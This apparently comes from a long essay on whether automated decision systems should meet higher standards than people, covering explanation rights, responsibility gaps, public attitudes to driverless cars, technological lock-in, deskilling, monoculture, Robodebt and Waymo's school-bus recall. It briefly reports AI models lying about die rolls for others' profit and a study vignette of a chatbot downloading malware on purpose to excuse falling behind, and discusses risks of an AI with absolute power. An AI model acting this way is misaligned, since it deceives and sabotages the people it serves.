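Opponents of the bar also reply that people's errors are no more evenly spread than a machine's. The example assumed that the 100 errors fell evenly over five towns. Real loan officers have favorites and prejudices, and the bail studies found some judges much more lenient than others with similar defendants. These patterns are harder to find than a machine's. An auditor can send a lending system the same application a thousand times, changing only the address, but a loan officer would soon notice the repetition, and her strictness may also vary with the time of day.

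The auditor also does not need to understand how the system works. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) reports the philosopher Maya Krishnan's argument that data on who got which result are enough to detect discrimination, and that developers can correct for it without explaining the model.

This is probably the best of the replies, but it shows only that someone could check. An auditor can't test a system its owner keeps secret, and she will find unfairness only toward the groups she thinks to look at. Equal results may also distract people from the more basic question of whether the system should be used at all. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *When is automated decision making legitimate?* that companies often find it fairly easy to equalize results between groups. Making facial analysis equally accurate for every race, for example, doesn't address people's fear that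 a government will use it to oppress them.

### A reason and a chance to reply

In 2009 Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to rate its teachers. Only 8% of its eighth graders were performing at grade level in math, and the city wanted to identify weak teachers it might fire. The model was complicated, and the firm that built it kept the details private. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Sarah Bax, a math teacher, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

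If IMPACT had been right about 95 of every 100 teachers the city fired, and school principals would have been right about only 90, the better record still wouldn't help a teacher who suspects she is one of the five fired by mistake. Without an explanation, she can't point out an error, such as the model using another class's test results, and she doesn't know what she should have done differently.

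The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses the IMPACT case in *The Right to Explanation*. She calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to have a say in the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account when they get a case wrong. She thinks this interest supports a right to explanation only in hierarchical institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts and many employers, and only if providing explanations isn't too burdensome. In her view, a decision-maker only has to explain the rules and how they led to the result, not the details of the computation.

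Software can also leave out the one fact that would change a decision. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan describe a system that decided which sick people should get a caregiver from the state. An assessor recorded no foot problems for one applicant, because the applicant was an amputee. Anyone reading the file with some common sense would have seen a reason for more help, but the software had no field for the amputation.

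Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* extends the duty to explain to the whole political community. If Northpointe's chief executive tells the engineers to prefer one idea of fairness to another, he may affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions, which previously nobody could do without going through legislatures and courts. Lazar thinks that people with such power must do more than use it for good ends. They also need public authorization, and they need to follow rules that others can enforce. He thinks that even a state that pursued good ends couldn't be legitimate if its citizens could never find out whether it kept to its rules.

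Lazar allows that a very important goal can override these requirements. The sepsis system, with 240 more timely diagnoses a year, might be important enough, but a model that ranks teachers probably isn't.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) gives the standard reply that human deciders are opaque too. A judge can state her reasons, but hunches she can't inspect also shape her decision, and nobody requires her to explain what happened in her brain. Zerilli and his co-authors suspect that people set an unrealistically high standard for machines because they overestimate how transparent humans are. Zerilli's group would accept from a machine the kind of explanation we accept from a person, in terms of its goals and beliefs. Researchers quoted in *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, complain that we compare algorithms with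 "human counterparts that we delude ourselves to understand".

Medicine gives this reply some support. As Buijsman reports, the bioethicist Alex London points out that doctors have often used treatments without any theory of why they work. London concludes that preferring an explainable system to a more accurate one can harm patients by leaving some diseases undiagnosed.

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think the reply wrongly compares software with a single person. Individuals seldom have full discretion in hiring, lending or college admissions. Bureaucracies make these decisions, with written rules, supervisors and appeals, which they adopted because individual people are inscrutable and biased. So a lending system should be compared with the bank's whole procedure, not with one loan officer's reasoning. This seems right, although some procedures exist mostly on paper. If a reviewer approves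 every refusal without reading it, applicants lose little when software takes over. Vredenburgh accepts this, and says her argument also applies to opaque human offices.

### Higher standards and lower ones

Someone can agree that people are opaque and still ask more of machines. *Algorithmic and human decision making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2021) gives the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. An explanation in terms of goals and beliefs would be that the plane's stability software "believed" the nose was pointing too high and "decided" to push it down. That explanation doesn't help prevent another crash, which requires knowing that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which failed.

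Engineers can often inspect and change an algorithm's design, which nobody can do with a brain. According to Günther and Kasirzadeh, this control makes people more responsible for what algorithms do than for what other humans do, so algorithms should by default meet a higher standard of transparency. They allow exceptions, for instance when the standard would block a powerful but opaque system that could lead to a breakthrough.

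The Boeing software suits their argument better than a modern neural network does. Engineers could trace the crash to one sensor, but knowing how many layers a network has doesn't explain why it refused a loan. The point about responsibility still holds, because a company that can't explain its model can retrain it or switch it off. The two sides may be closer than they look, since Zerilli says in a later paper only that explanations in terms of reasons will often be enough, and considers when deeper ones are necessary.

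Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023), by contrast, argue in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that a hospital may sometimes use a system that is less accurate than its doctors because the system is cheaper or faster. Suppose a doctor gets 95% of diagnoses right and sees 1,000 patients in the time that a system with 92% accuracy sees 3,000. The doctor gets 950 right and the system 2,760. If no other doctor is available, insisting on the more accurate option leaves 2,000 patients with no diagnosis. This opportunity cost argument doesn't depend on the system being more accurate than the doctor.

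The sacrifice may be small in practice. In a review of musculoskeletal radiology, AI did better than clinicians in 38% of the studies and worse in 3.8%, by about 5% on average. But the measure of accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal mistakes. If one patient in 100 has cancer, a system that never finds any is 99% accurate.

Mainz and colleagues also recognize that spending savings elsewhere can shift help from one group of patients to another. Suppose a hospital switches to a cheaper, slightly worse test for gastric cancer and spends the savings on treating broken ankles. Far more people break ankles than get gastric cancer, so total welfare might rise, but many philosophers deny that slightly better ankle treatment for any number of people can justify a missed cancer. Mainz and colleagues don't try to settle that dispute. Their argument is safest when the hospital accepts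 worse detection of a mild disease in order to treat a severe one better.

A stricter proposal is to give everyone a right to a human decision. European data protection law already includes a version of this, a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the effects are serious. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court held that a risk score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers several possible grounds for such a right, including accuracy, participation and the giving of reasons, and finds that none supports it in general. He would replace it with a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

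Two of his examples show what can be lost by rejecting an algorithm and by relying on one. The city of Flint, Michigan, had a very effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes, but gave it up in 2018 under pressure from residents. The people who took over found bad pipes at a far lower rate. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only because one official took the trouble to look into it.

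Taylor needed somebody with the power to correct the machine. A right of appeal would have given her that without requiring a person to make every first decision, and Flint could have kept its tool. But Huq's proposal still leaves a choice between kinds of fairness, because a calibrated score, in the narrow sense of the example above, would still wrongly flag more harmless people in one group than in another.

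Having a person make the final decision guarantees less than people expect. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They got 55.5% right without help and 53.9% with help from a system that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with a more accurate system did worse than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they stopped making an effort. The Kentucky and Wisconsin courts also gained little from giving judges a score.

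Buijsman concludes that the final decision, not the system, needs an explanation. He would avoid arrangements in which AI in effect decides and a person checks the result. Instead, AI should support the decision in ways that let the person explain it without mentioning the system. A bank might have software look for missing documents while a loan officer weighs the application. The bank would then lose some accuracy wherever an AI deciding alone would have done better.

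### Deaths that nobody answers for

Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city, and in 70 of those deaths the police can name a driver who was to blame. Driverless cars cut the total to 20, but there is no driver to blame for those deaths. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap in 2004. A machine that learns may do something its makers neither intended nor could foresee, so it seems unfair to blame them and pointless to blame the machine.

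People seem to react to the gap in responsibility. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) summarizes an experiment by Stuart and Kneer in which 513 people read about decisions that put others at risk. When harm followed, they blamed an AI less than they blamed a human or a company. Stuart and Kneer think that after a bad outcome, people look for a human who can be held responsible.

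People may blame the wrong person when software fails. British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over about twenty years because of flawed software. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, who cite this case, also observe that software makes a decision seem to come from no one, so people have no obvious person to argue with.

The reply is that the law can decide who is liable. Britain has done this for self-driving cars. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer has to compensate the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each approved vehicle must also have a company that answers for how it drives. For public offices, a contributor to the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog suggests keeping the standard of explanation that officials already have to meet. An agency would then remain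 fully responsible for its decisions, however it reached them, and citizens could question them in ordinary language.

Holding a company liable may work better than the system we have for human drivers, who often have little money and sometimes flee, as the driver of the Nissan did in the Cruise accident. But the law can't create a person who feels guilty, and a company can pay damages and treat them as a cost of doing business. Some families will find this much worse than seeing a driver in court, and that isn't irrational. Still, most families of the dead would surely rather have the person back, and it is hard to believe that 80 more people should die each year so that families have someone to blame.

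The responsibility gap is a good reason to settle who will answer for a system before anyone uses it, but a poor reason for a long delay. The case for delay gets stronger if nobody settles this, for example because a developer's contract leaves all the risk with a hospital that cannot inspect the system.

### Good neighbors and good judges

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) challenged the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone. MIRI's researchers had stressed how hard it is to specify what people value. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a genie that is asked to get your mother out of a burning building and does it by throwing her out. Barnett argued that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, understood such wishes and gave reasonable answers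 to ethical questions. He concluded that people would soon be able to ask a model which outcomes are good and get answers about as reliable as an ordinary person's.

Barnett considered the objection that avoiding catastrophe takes much better than human-level moral judgment. He called this standard "unreasonable" and inconsistent with MIRI's own essays. Yudkowsky's genie essay was about capturing the reader's own judgments, and most readers are not moral geniuses.

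Barnett claimed only that GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones, and he said it might not care about the difference. His claim leaves open whether the model would reliably act morally. For example, the models that misreported die rolls for other people's profit could probably have explained why lying is wrong.

His post appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. In the comments, he asked whether a very moral and intelligent human who became godlike would really destroy the world. One reader answered "Probably yes," arguing that someone with that much power would have to leave other people free while stopping any of them from causing a catastrophe, and could go wrong in many ways. The reader added that morality differs between roles, so a good neighbor isn't necessarily a good judge or general, and that hardly anyone has thought seriously about how to be a good god-emperor.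 Another commenter said that an AI with only human wisdom would destroy humanity, just as humans are on track to do.

Barnett reasonably answered that Yudkowsky himself would rather enhance human intelligence than build AI from scratch, and that enhanced humans wouldn't have superhuman moral judgment either. The reply was that intelligence helps with moral judgment, and that Yudkowsky regards enhancing humans as the least bad option rather than a safe one.

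The argument that moral standards depend on roles seems right. We expect a judge to withdraw from a friend's case, but we accept a neighbor taking a friend's side in a quarrel. Holding an AI judge to the stricter standard isn't a double standard, because a human judge would have the same duty. The standard should also rise with the power of the role, so a program that sorts a clinic's mail needs to be only as ethical as an ordinary clerk.

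Comparison with humans is hardest for AI systems whose role no human has held. A chatbot that advises a hundred million people does what a friend does in each conversation, but the company that sets its habits has an influence more like a national broadcaster's. Comparing the chatbot with the average friend ignores that reach. In the extreme case, an AI with absolute power over humanity would replace no human ruler. Rejecting it for falling short of an ideal isn't the nirvana fallacy, because people can leave the role unfilled.

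### Is the higher demand only a bias?

Bloom blames the public's hostility to driverless cars partly on irrationality, and experimental evidence supports him. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) asked Americans how safe a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% said they would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver. If people behave this way, a regulator who adopts RAND's 10% rule will save few lives at first, because most people will stay out of the cars.

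The researchers suspected two biases, algorithm aversion and people's tendency to think they are better than average. The typical participant believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as she did. People who rated their own driving highly also demanded more of self-driving cars.

In a third study, with 1,925 people, the researchers tried to correct the second bias by telling half of the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants then rated their own driving about 12 percentile points lower and became less demanding about human taxi drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars didn't change detectably. On average, people wanted a human driver who was safer than 68% of drivers and a self-driving car that was safer than 79%.

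This result counts against blaming the demand on vanity, since reducing the vanity left the demand unchanged. The remaining gap of 11 points may be algorithm aversion, but that is a name for the preference, not an explanation of it. Some participants may have had reasons, such as doubting that a company's safety figures were honest. The demand isn't extreme either, since someone who drives more safely than 79% of people is roughly the careful and competent driver whom British law takes as its standard. The survey also asked what people would accept for themselves in an imaginary future, not what the government should allow.

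Other preferences look more like plain error. Shariff and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing and a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. The vaccine they rejected had about half the total risk. People seem to feel betrayed when something meant to protect them hurts them, and that would include a self-driving car advertised as a lifesaver.

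Manoli and colleagues tested whether people blame all AIs for what one does. In their first experiment, participants read about a chatbot or human assistant who deliberately downloaded malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind. In both cases, participants then thought worse of the assistant and of assistants of the same kind. In the second experiment, the assistant had a name, and the questions were about AIs or humans in general. The misconduct still lowered people's opinion of AIs in general, but not of humans in general.

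Part of that inference is reasonable, since copies of one model share its faults, but it is much weaker when it extends to another company's system. The experiments also don't show a uniform prejudice against machines. In the second experiment, people judged the individual AI less harshly than the individual human, and Manoli and colleagues mention earlier work in which discrimination by a human caused more outrage than discrimination by an AI.

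Even if psychologists proved that most people demand more of machines out of prejudice, the demand could still be right. A man may insist on seat belts only because he once saw a gruesome crash, but he is right about them. To reject his view, one would have to show that seat belts don't work. Philosophers call the mistake of judging a claim by its origin the genetic fallacy.

The origin of a feeling matters when the feeling is the only evidence. If people believe that machines must be safer than humans because it seems obvious, and a psychologist shows that it would seem obvious to them whether or not it was true, they have lost their reason for believing it. But Vredenburgh's argument about fired teachers and the arithmetic of the five towns don't rest on a feeling about machines, so an opponent has to find a false premise or a bad step in them.

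The same rule applies to opponents of the requirement. Many people who want a system released quickly will make money from it, which is a good reason to check their figures but doesn't show that the figures are wrong.

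## How deployment can entrench a flawed system

A system in use can become hard to remove or replace even when people know its flaws. This entrenchment can determine whether early release was worthwhile. Early release looked like an easy choice in the sepsis example because hospitals could install the present system today and replace it with a better one next year. In the rough version of RAND's calculation, self-driving cars that never improved and kept better ones off the road saved less than a quarter as many lives as waiting 20 years for nearly perfect cars.

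Opponents of the requirement usually answer that software is easier to correct than people are. They have good evidence for this, but the code is only one thing that keeps a system in place. Customers build their work around it, staff get out of practice, rival methods disappear, and officials defend it.

### Why later buyers copy earlier ones

In the 1980s the economist Brian Arthur showed how a worse technology can beat a better one and then stay in use. Economists usually assume that a product becomes less attractive as demand grows, because it costs more to supply. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive once engineers have used the best sites for dams. Many technologies go the other way. Their makers learn from use and remove faults, and customers gain from having the same equipment as everyone else. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*,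 treats each buyer's choice as a comparison of two sums:

> value of A = how well A suits the buyer + (gain per earlier user × number already using A)
>
> value of B = how well B suits the buyer + (gain per earlier user × number already using B)

Suppose two companies sell sepsis warning systems, A and B. Half of the country's hospitals would rate A at 70 points and B at 50, and the other half would rate A at 50 and B at 60. Each hospital that buys a system makes it worth half a point more to the next buyer, because more nurses know how to use it and its maker has more cases to learn from. If A has 30 users and B has 5, A is worth 50 + 15 = 65 points to a hospital in the second group and B is worth 60 + 2.5 = 62.5, so the hospital buys A although B suits it better.

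Hospitals in the second group do this whenever A is more than 20 users ahead. From then on every hospital buys A, so its lead can only grow. The first group switches to B only if B is more than 40 ahead. If hospitals buy in random order, the lead rises and falls like a gambler's winnings on coin tosses until it crosses one of those limits. A is better on average, scoring 60 points to B's 55, and it wins about two times in three. The rest of the time the country ends up with B, only because a run of hospitals that preferred B happened to buy early.

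Once a system dominates the market, its flaws drive away fewer buyers. Suppose A has 100 users and B has none when auditors discover that A misses many elderly patients, and every hospital marks it down by 15 points. Even a hospital that always preferred B would give A 85 points and B 60. A government could subsidize B, but the subsidy would have to be worth more than 25 points to change a single purchase, and the amount needed would rise with every additional hospital that bought A. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily shift such a market.

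Arthur's model leaves out some ways to escape lock-in. Its buyers choose one at a time, cannot wait, and never agree to switch together, whereas a health ministry can order a change. If the gains from extra users level off, both systems can survive. Arthur considered the QWERTY keyboard, his best-known example, plainly inefficient for touch-typing, but other economists doubt that its rivals were ever much faster.

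### The mortgage score that outlived its replacements

American mortgage lending is a better-documented case. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, buy a large share of the country's home loans from lenders. Since the 1990s they have relied on one formula, now known as Classic FICO, to rate borrowers. Newer formulas use more information, such as whether a tenant pays the rent on time.

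In 2018 Congress told the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to create a process for approving newer scores. According to FHFA's *Credit Scores*, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T passed tests of accuracy and reliability in October 2022. The agency planned the switch for late 2025, but in January 2025 it postponed the switch indefinitely after industry feedback. In April 2026 Fannie and Freddie began accepting VantageScore 4.0 from a limited group of lenders, and FHFA's *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) announced the first new mortgage scores "in decades". Any approved lender has been able to use VantageScore since September 9. As of October 2, 2026, Fannie and Freddie still did not accept loans scored with FICO 10T, and Classic FICO had no retirement date.

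It took nearly four years for one better score to go from approval to general use, and the other is still waiting. The delay came from the systems and practices built around the old score, not from accuracy, since FHFA describes the newer models as more predictive of default. Fannie and Freddie published a decade of past scores, covering tens of millions of loans, so that the market could see how the new formula behaved. They also had to align their fees under the two scores. Lenders and their software suppliers needed notice, and a survey about the changeover drew nearly a thousand responses.

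A delay that long would make early release the worse choice in the sepsis example. Early release gains 240 diagnoses before the better system is ready, but the hospitals then lose 20 for every month they keep the old one, so early release leads to fewer diagnoses overall if the replacement is more than a year late. If it is 46 months late, as VantageScore was, the hospitals end up 680 diagnoses worse off than if they had spent the first year with no system.

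This calculation favors waiting, because it assumes that hospitals with no system would install the better one as soon as it was ready. It would also have been unreasonable to tell lenders in the 1990s to do without a score until VantageScore 4.0 arrived. The slow replacement of Classic FICO is a drawback to weigh against decades of use, and probably a fairly small one. A regulator deciding about a new system should still ask how long its customers will take to stop using it.

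### Doctors who get out of practice

A hospital can go back to its old way of working only if its staff can still do the work. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. The doctors were looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of their skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. The clinics were in a trial that used the AI only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

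*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared the three months before AI was introduced with the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | AI in use? | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
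| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

After the AI arrived, doctors at the clinics did about three percentage points better at finding adenomas with it than without it. But even with AI, they were finding fewer adenomas than the same doctors had found without it a few months before. AI's advantage over humans can therefore grow because the humans have got worse. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such a decline may account for part of the benefit in earlier randomized trials, which also compared AI-assisted examinations with unaided ones by doctors who were using AI at the time.

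The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two smaller gaps could be. The fall also has a serious rival explanation. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have differed from the earlier ones. The researchers adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics and still found a decline. They found no decline in the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind.

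A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, so AI neither helped them nor left them worse. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but nearly all of that remaining gain disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase.

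Pedersen's group points out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The decline may therefore be temporary. If so, the Norwegian study is somewhat reassuring for a hospital that decides to remove its AI for good. But a hospital whose AI fails for an afternoon, or that wants to test its AI against its doctors, could see the same decline as the Polish clinics.

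The other evidence is limited. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI in only one study, the Polish one. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a three-year study of AI-assisted colonoscopy by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". According to Pedersen and colleagues, doctors in that study maintained their unaided detection rates, though over three years they might have improved anyway. None of these studies can show what happens to doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to work without it.

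Losing a skill doesn't always matter, but it can make a flawed AI system hard to replace. If a hospital discovers after ten years that its system neglects some patients, it needs people who can do the job while someone repairs the system, and by then the experienced doctors may have retired. If they have, the only alternative is no service at all, and almost any system looks good compared with that. Finding out later whether AI improved on the staff requires measuring the staff's performance before the AI is deployed.

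### When everyone uses the same tool

In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a tool can make overall results worse when all firms use it, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own staff. They called this algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop, which leaves the whole harvest vulnerable to one disease.

Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same three applicants, one of whom is outstanding. Staff at each firm rank her first 80% of the time and last otherwise. Both firms can buy an algorithm that ranks her first 90% of the time and last otherwise. The firms choose in random order, and the second picks from the remaining two applicants.

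| Who ranks the applicants | Firm X hires her | Firm Y hires her | Nobody hires her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at both firms | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| Algorithm at X, staff at Y | 54% | 44% | 2% |
| Algorithm at both firms | 45% | 45% | 10% |

If both firms rely on staff, the candidate goes unhired only when both groups miss her, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If both use the algorithm, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, and she goes unhired 10% of the time. Each firm still has a sensible reason to buy the algorithm. Firm X raises its chance of hiring her from 48% to 54% by buying it, which lowers Firm Y's chance to 44%. Firm Y then buys it too and recovers to 45%. Both firms now do worse than when they started, but if only one went back to its staff, its chance would fall to 44%. Monoculture therefore entrenches a system as well as spreading its errors.

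Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same thing can happen under several standard models of how people and algorithms make mistakes. In this example, the firms switch to the algorithm and end up worse off only if its accuracy is between about 89% and 96%. Below that range, one firm keeps its staff. Above it, the algorithm alone does better than two independent groups of people, and everyone gains.

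The example also assumes that the two firms' staffs make unrelated mistakes. If both staffs shared a prejudice that made them overlook the same people, applying to the second firm would not help her. She would go unhired 20% of the time, and the algorithm would be an improvement. Human monocultures like this exist, and critics of monoculture sometimes leave them out of the comparison.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result is mathematical, but researchers have since measured shared errors in real products. In 2023 Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and their colleagues examined commercial systems from several companies that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, they consistently found people whom every available system failed. When a company improved its system, most of the benefit went to people whom a competitor's system already classified correctly. So buying from different suppliers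 may not protect an applicant if the suppliers' products fail alike. The study tested classification rather than hiring, and it doesn't show how much harm the shared failures did.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends Arthur's idea to people who accept a chatbot's answers without checking them. Each user saves time, and one person's carelessness does little damage, but if most people do this, the standards of evidence that everyone relies on may decline. The argument is theoretical, and Hila thinks institutions can prevent the decline by agreeing on rules for checking.

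### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted from 2015 to 2019, mainly because the government defended it. It was a simple program for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, with no AI in the modern sense. The program spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight while receiving benefits.

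The method gives wrong results whenever someone's income is uneven. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The program spread the A$26,000 over the whole year and calculated that the student had A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The student then received a letter and had to find old payslips to disprove the debt. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and could ask employers for pay records. The automated scheme eventually started as many as 20,000 cases in a week.

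In 2021 Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission led by former judge Catherine Holmes reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

The commission set out in detail why the scheme survived years of objections. In 2014, before it began, government lawyers had advised that the law did not permit debts based on averaging, but ministers went ahead. The government had counted the expected savings in its budget, so ending the scheme would have left a gap. Most people who got a letter faced a modest debt on their own, and many just paid. A tribunal threw out some debts, and from 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, explained why the method was unlawful. The department didn't appeal those decisions, so no higher court ruled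 on the method, and it kept sending letters. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, officials misled his office about the legal advice. The scheme ended only after Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued, took her case to the Federal Court and the government conceded in 2019.

Robodebt was less accurate than the staff it replaced, and a comparison of the two on a few hundred old cases would have shown this. It is therefore a poor argument against releasing systems that outperform people. It is evidence only against careless arguments for early release, in which someone assumes that a cheaper and faster system must be at least as good.

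Still, Robodebt's inaccuracy had little to do with why it lasted. A government can also spend the expected savings from an accurate system in advance, and that system's victims are also scattered and lack the means to sue. The lending system that wrongly refused 60 people, all in the poorest town, would have the same protection. Its owner could also answer complaints by pointing to a lower error rate than the loan officers had, an excuse Robodebt's defenders never had.

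### Correcting software and correcting people

Once ministers decided to stop Robodebt's averaging, the program stopped. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Kleinberg's co-authors on the New York bail study, argues that algorithms are generally easier to correct than people. His 2019 *New York Times* essay, *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, compared two of his own studies.

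In an earlier study, published in 2004, Sendhil Mullainathan and Marianne Bertrand sent employers nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés of identical quality, with either white-sounding or Black-sounding names. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more calls. The fieldwork took months, and the result gave no way to identify the people responsible or change their minds.

The later study, led by Ziad Obermeyer, examined software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future cost as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, the software ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the fault by analyzing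 records. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that also predicted health, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Human practices can also be hard to change. In 2017 the sociologist Lincoln Quillian and his colleagues combined field experiments on American hiring since 1989 and found no decline in discrimination against Black applicants over those 25 years. Kentucky judges, required by law to consider risk scores, gradually returned to their old habits. Customs can trap even people who would individually like to change. *The partial adoption trap* (Ercole, 2026) models doctors who use AI to write up their notes but never reorganize their clinics around it. A doctor who reorganizes alone bears all the disruption, but most of the benefit appears only if enough colleagues do the same, so everyone uses the tool only a little. Staff who have worked without AI for decades may be as locked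 into their practices as software buyers are into their products.

Mullainathan's comparison leaves out some of the difficulty. The software had been ranking patients for years before anyone obtained the hospital records needed to see the fault, and the fault was easier to fix because the manufacturer was willing to cooperate. He acknowledges that algorithms need regulators who can inspect them.

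### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Between the start of autumn 2025 and early December, cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo cars passing stopped buses about 20 times. Federal safety officials had already opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed another case.

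Waymo's software had a dangerous fault, the evidence was clear, and the company wanted to fix it. Waymo changed the software in November and in December filed a recall covering more than 3,000 cars. In this kind of recall, the company sends new code to the whole fleet, so the cars didn't have to visit a garage and the fix took less time than any government would need to retrain 3,000 human drivers.

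But the school district counted several more violations after Waymo had told it that an update was in place, and others in January 2026, when the National Transportation Safety Board began its own investigation. In one of the January cases, according to the board's early findings, a car stopped and queried a remote employee about whether the bus's signals were on. The employee wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. New driving software would not have prevented that mistake, although a different rule about when to trust the employee might have.

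A school district police official said that about 98% of human drivers who get a ticket for passing a bus never get another, and that Waymo's system did not seem to be learning in the same way. The comparison is unfair to Waymo. One person may meet a stopped bus only a few times a year, while Waymo's cars are on the road all day and all count as the same driver. A person who isn't caught again also hasn't necessarily reformed. A fairer measure would be violations per stopped bus encountered, which neither side has published. Still, the figure shows that ordinary enforcement has some effect on people, which Mullainathan tends to underrate in his argument.

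The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while buses were picking up and dropping off children. Waymo refused, and when it announced the recall it cited its good record with pedestrians. The refusal was defensible on Waymo's overall figures, since passengers would otherwise have traveled with human drivers, who injure more people per mile. But the district had asked about the few hours around school buses, and nobody had calculated the risk for those hours. Waymo's strong average record made it easier to keep running a system with a known fault, although neither Waymo nor the district reported any injuries from the fault.

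### What an update cannot change

Updating works best when outsiders can see a fault, the cause lies in the code, and the owner wants to fix it. Passing a school bus is a visible fault that the owner wants to fix, and its cause lies mostly in the code, yet the repair still took several attempts. Engineers can fix a misread sign or a wrong drug dose in the same way, and the correction reaches every copy at once. This is an advantage over people and the best argument for releasing an accurate system that still has minor faults.

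Faults that nobody notices don't get fixed. A driver wrongly caught by a bus camera can notice the mistake, but a rejected borrower cannot see that the bank accepted a similar applicant in the next town. Updating a system also can't restore the money and sleep that people lost over false debts, or bring a retired doctor back to the ward. Classic FICO remained in use even though two better formulas were ready in 2022.

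Owners also have to want the change, and entrenchment gives them less reason to. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a company that sells an AI system and a customer that can monitor it for harm. A customer who can't threaten to leave has less use for evidence of harm and so monitors less. The company is then less likely to face a penalty and spends less on making the system safe. In their numerical example, the system would do harm 60% of the time if the company did nothing. The company reduces this to 37% when switching costs are high and to 27% when they are low. Adding strong independent audits brings it to zero.

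The numbers in the example are invented, and it assumes audits powerful enough to eliminate harm. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and it weakens the claim that companies will fix their systems after release. A company has the most reason to respond to complaints while it is still competing for customers, which is also when it has the least experience of how its system fails.

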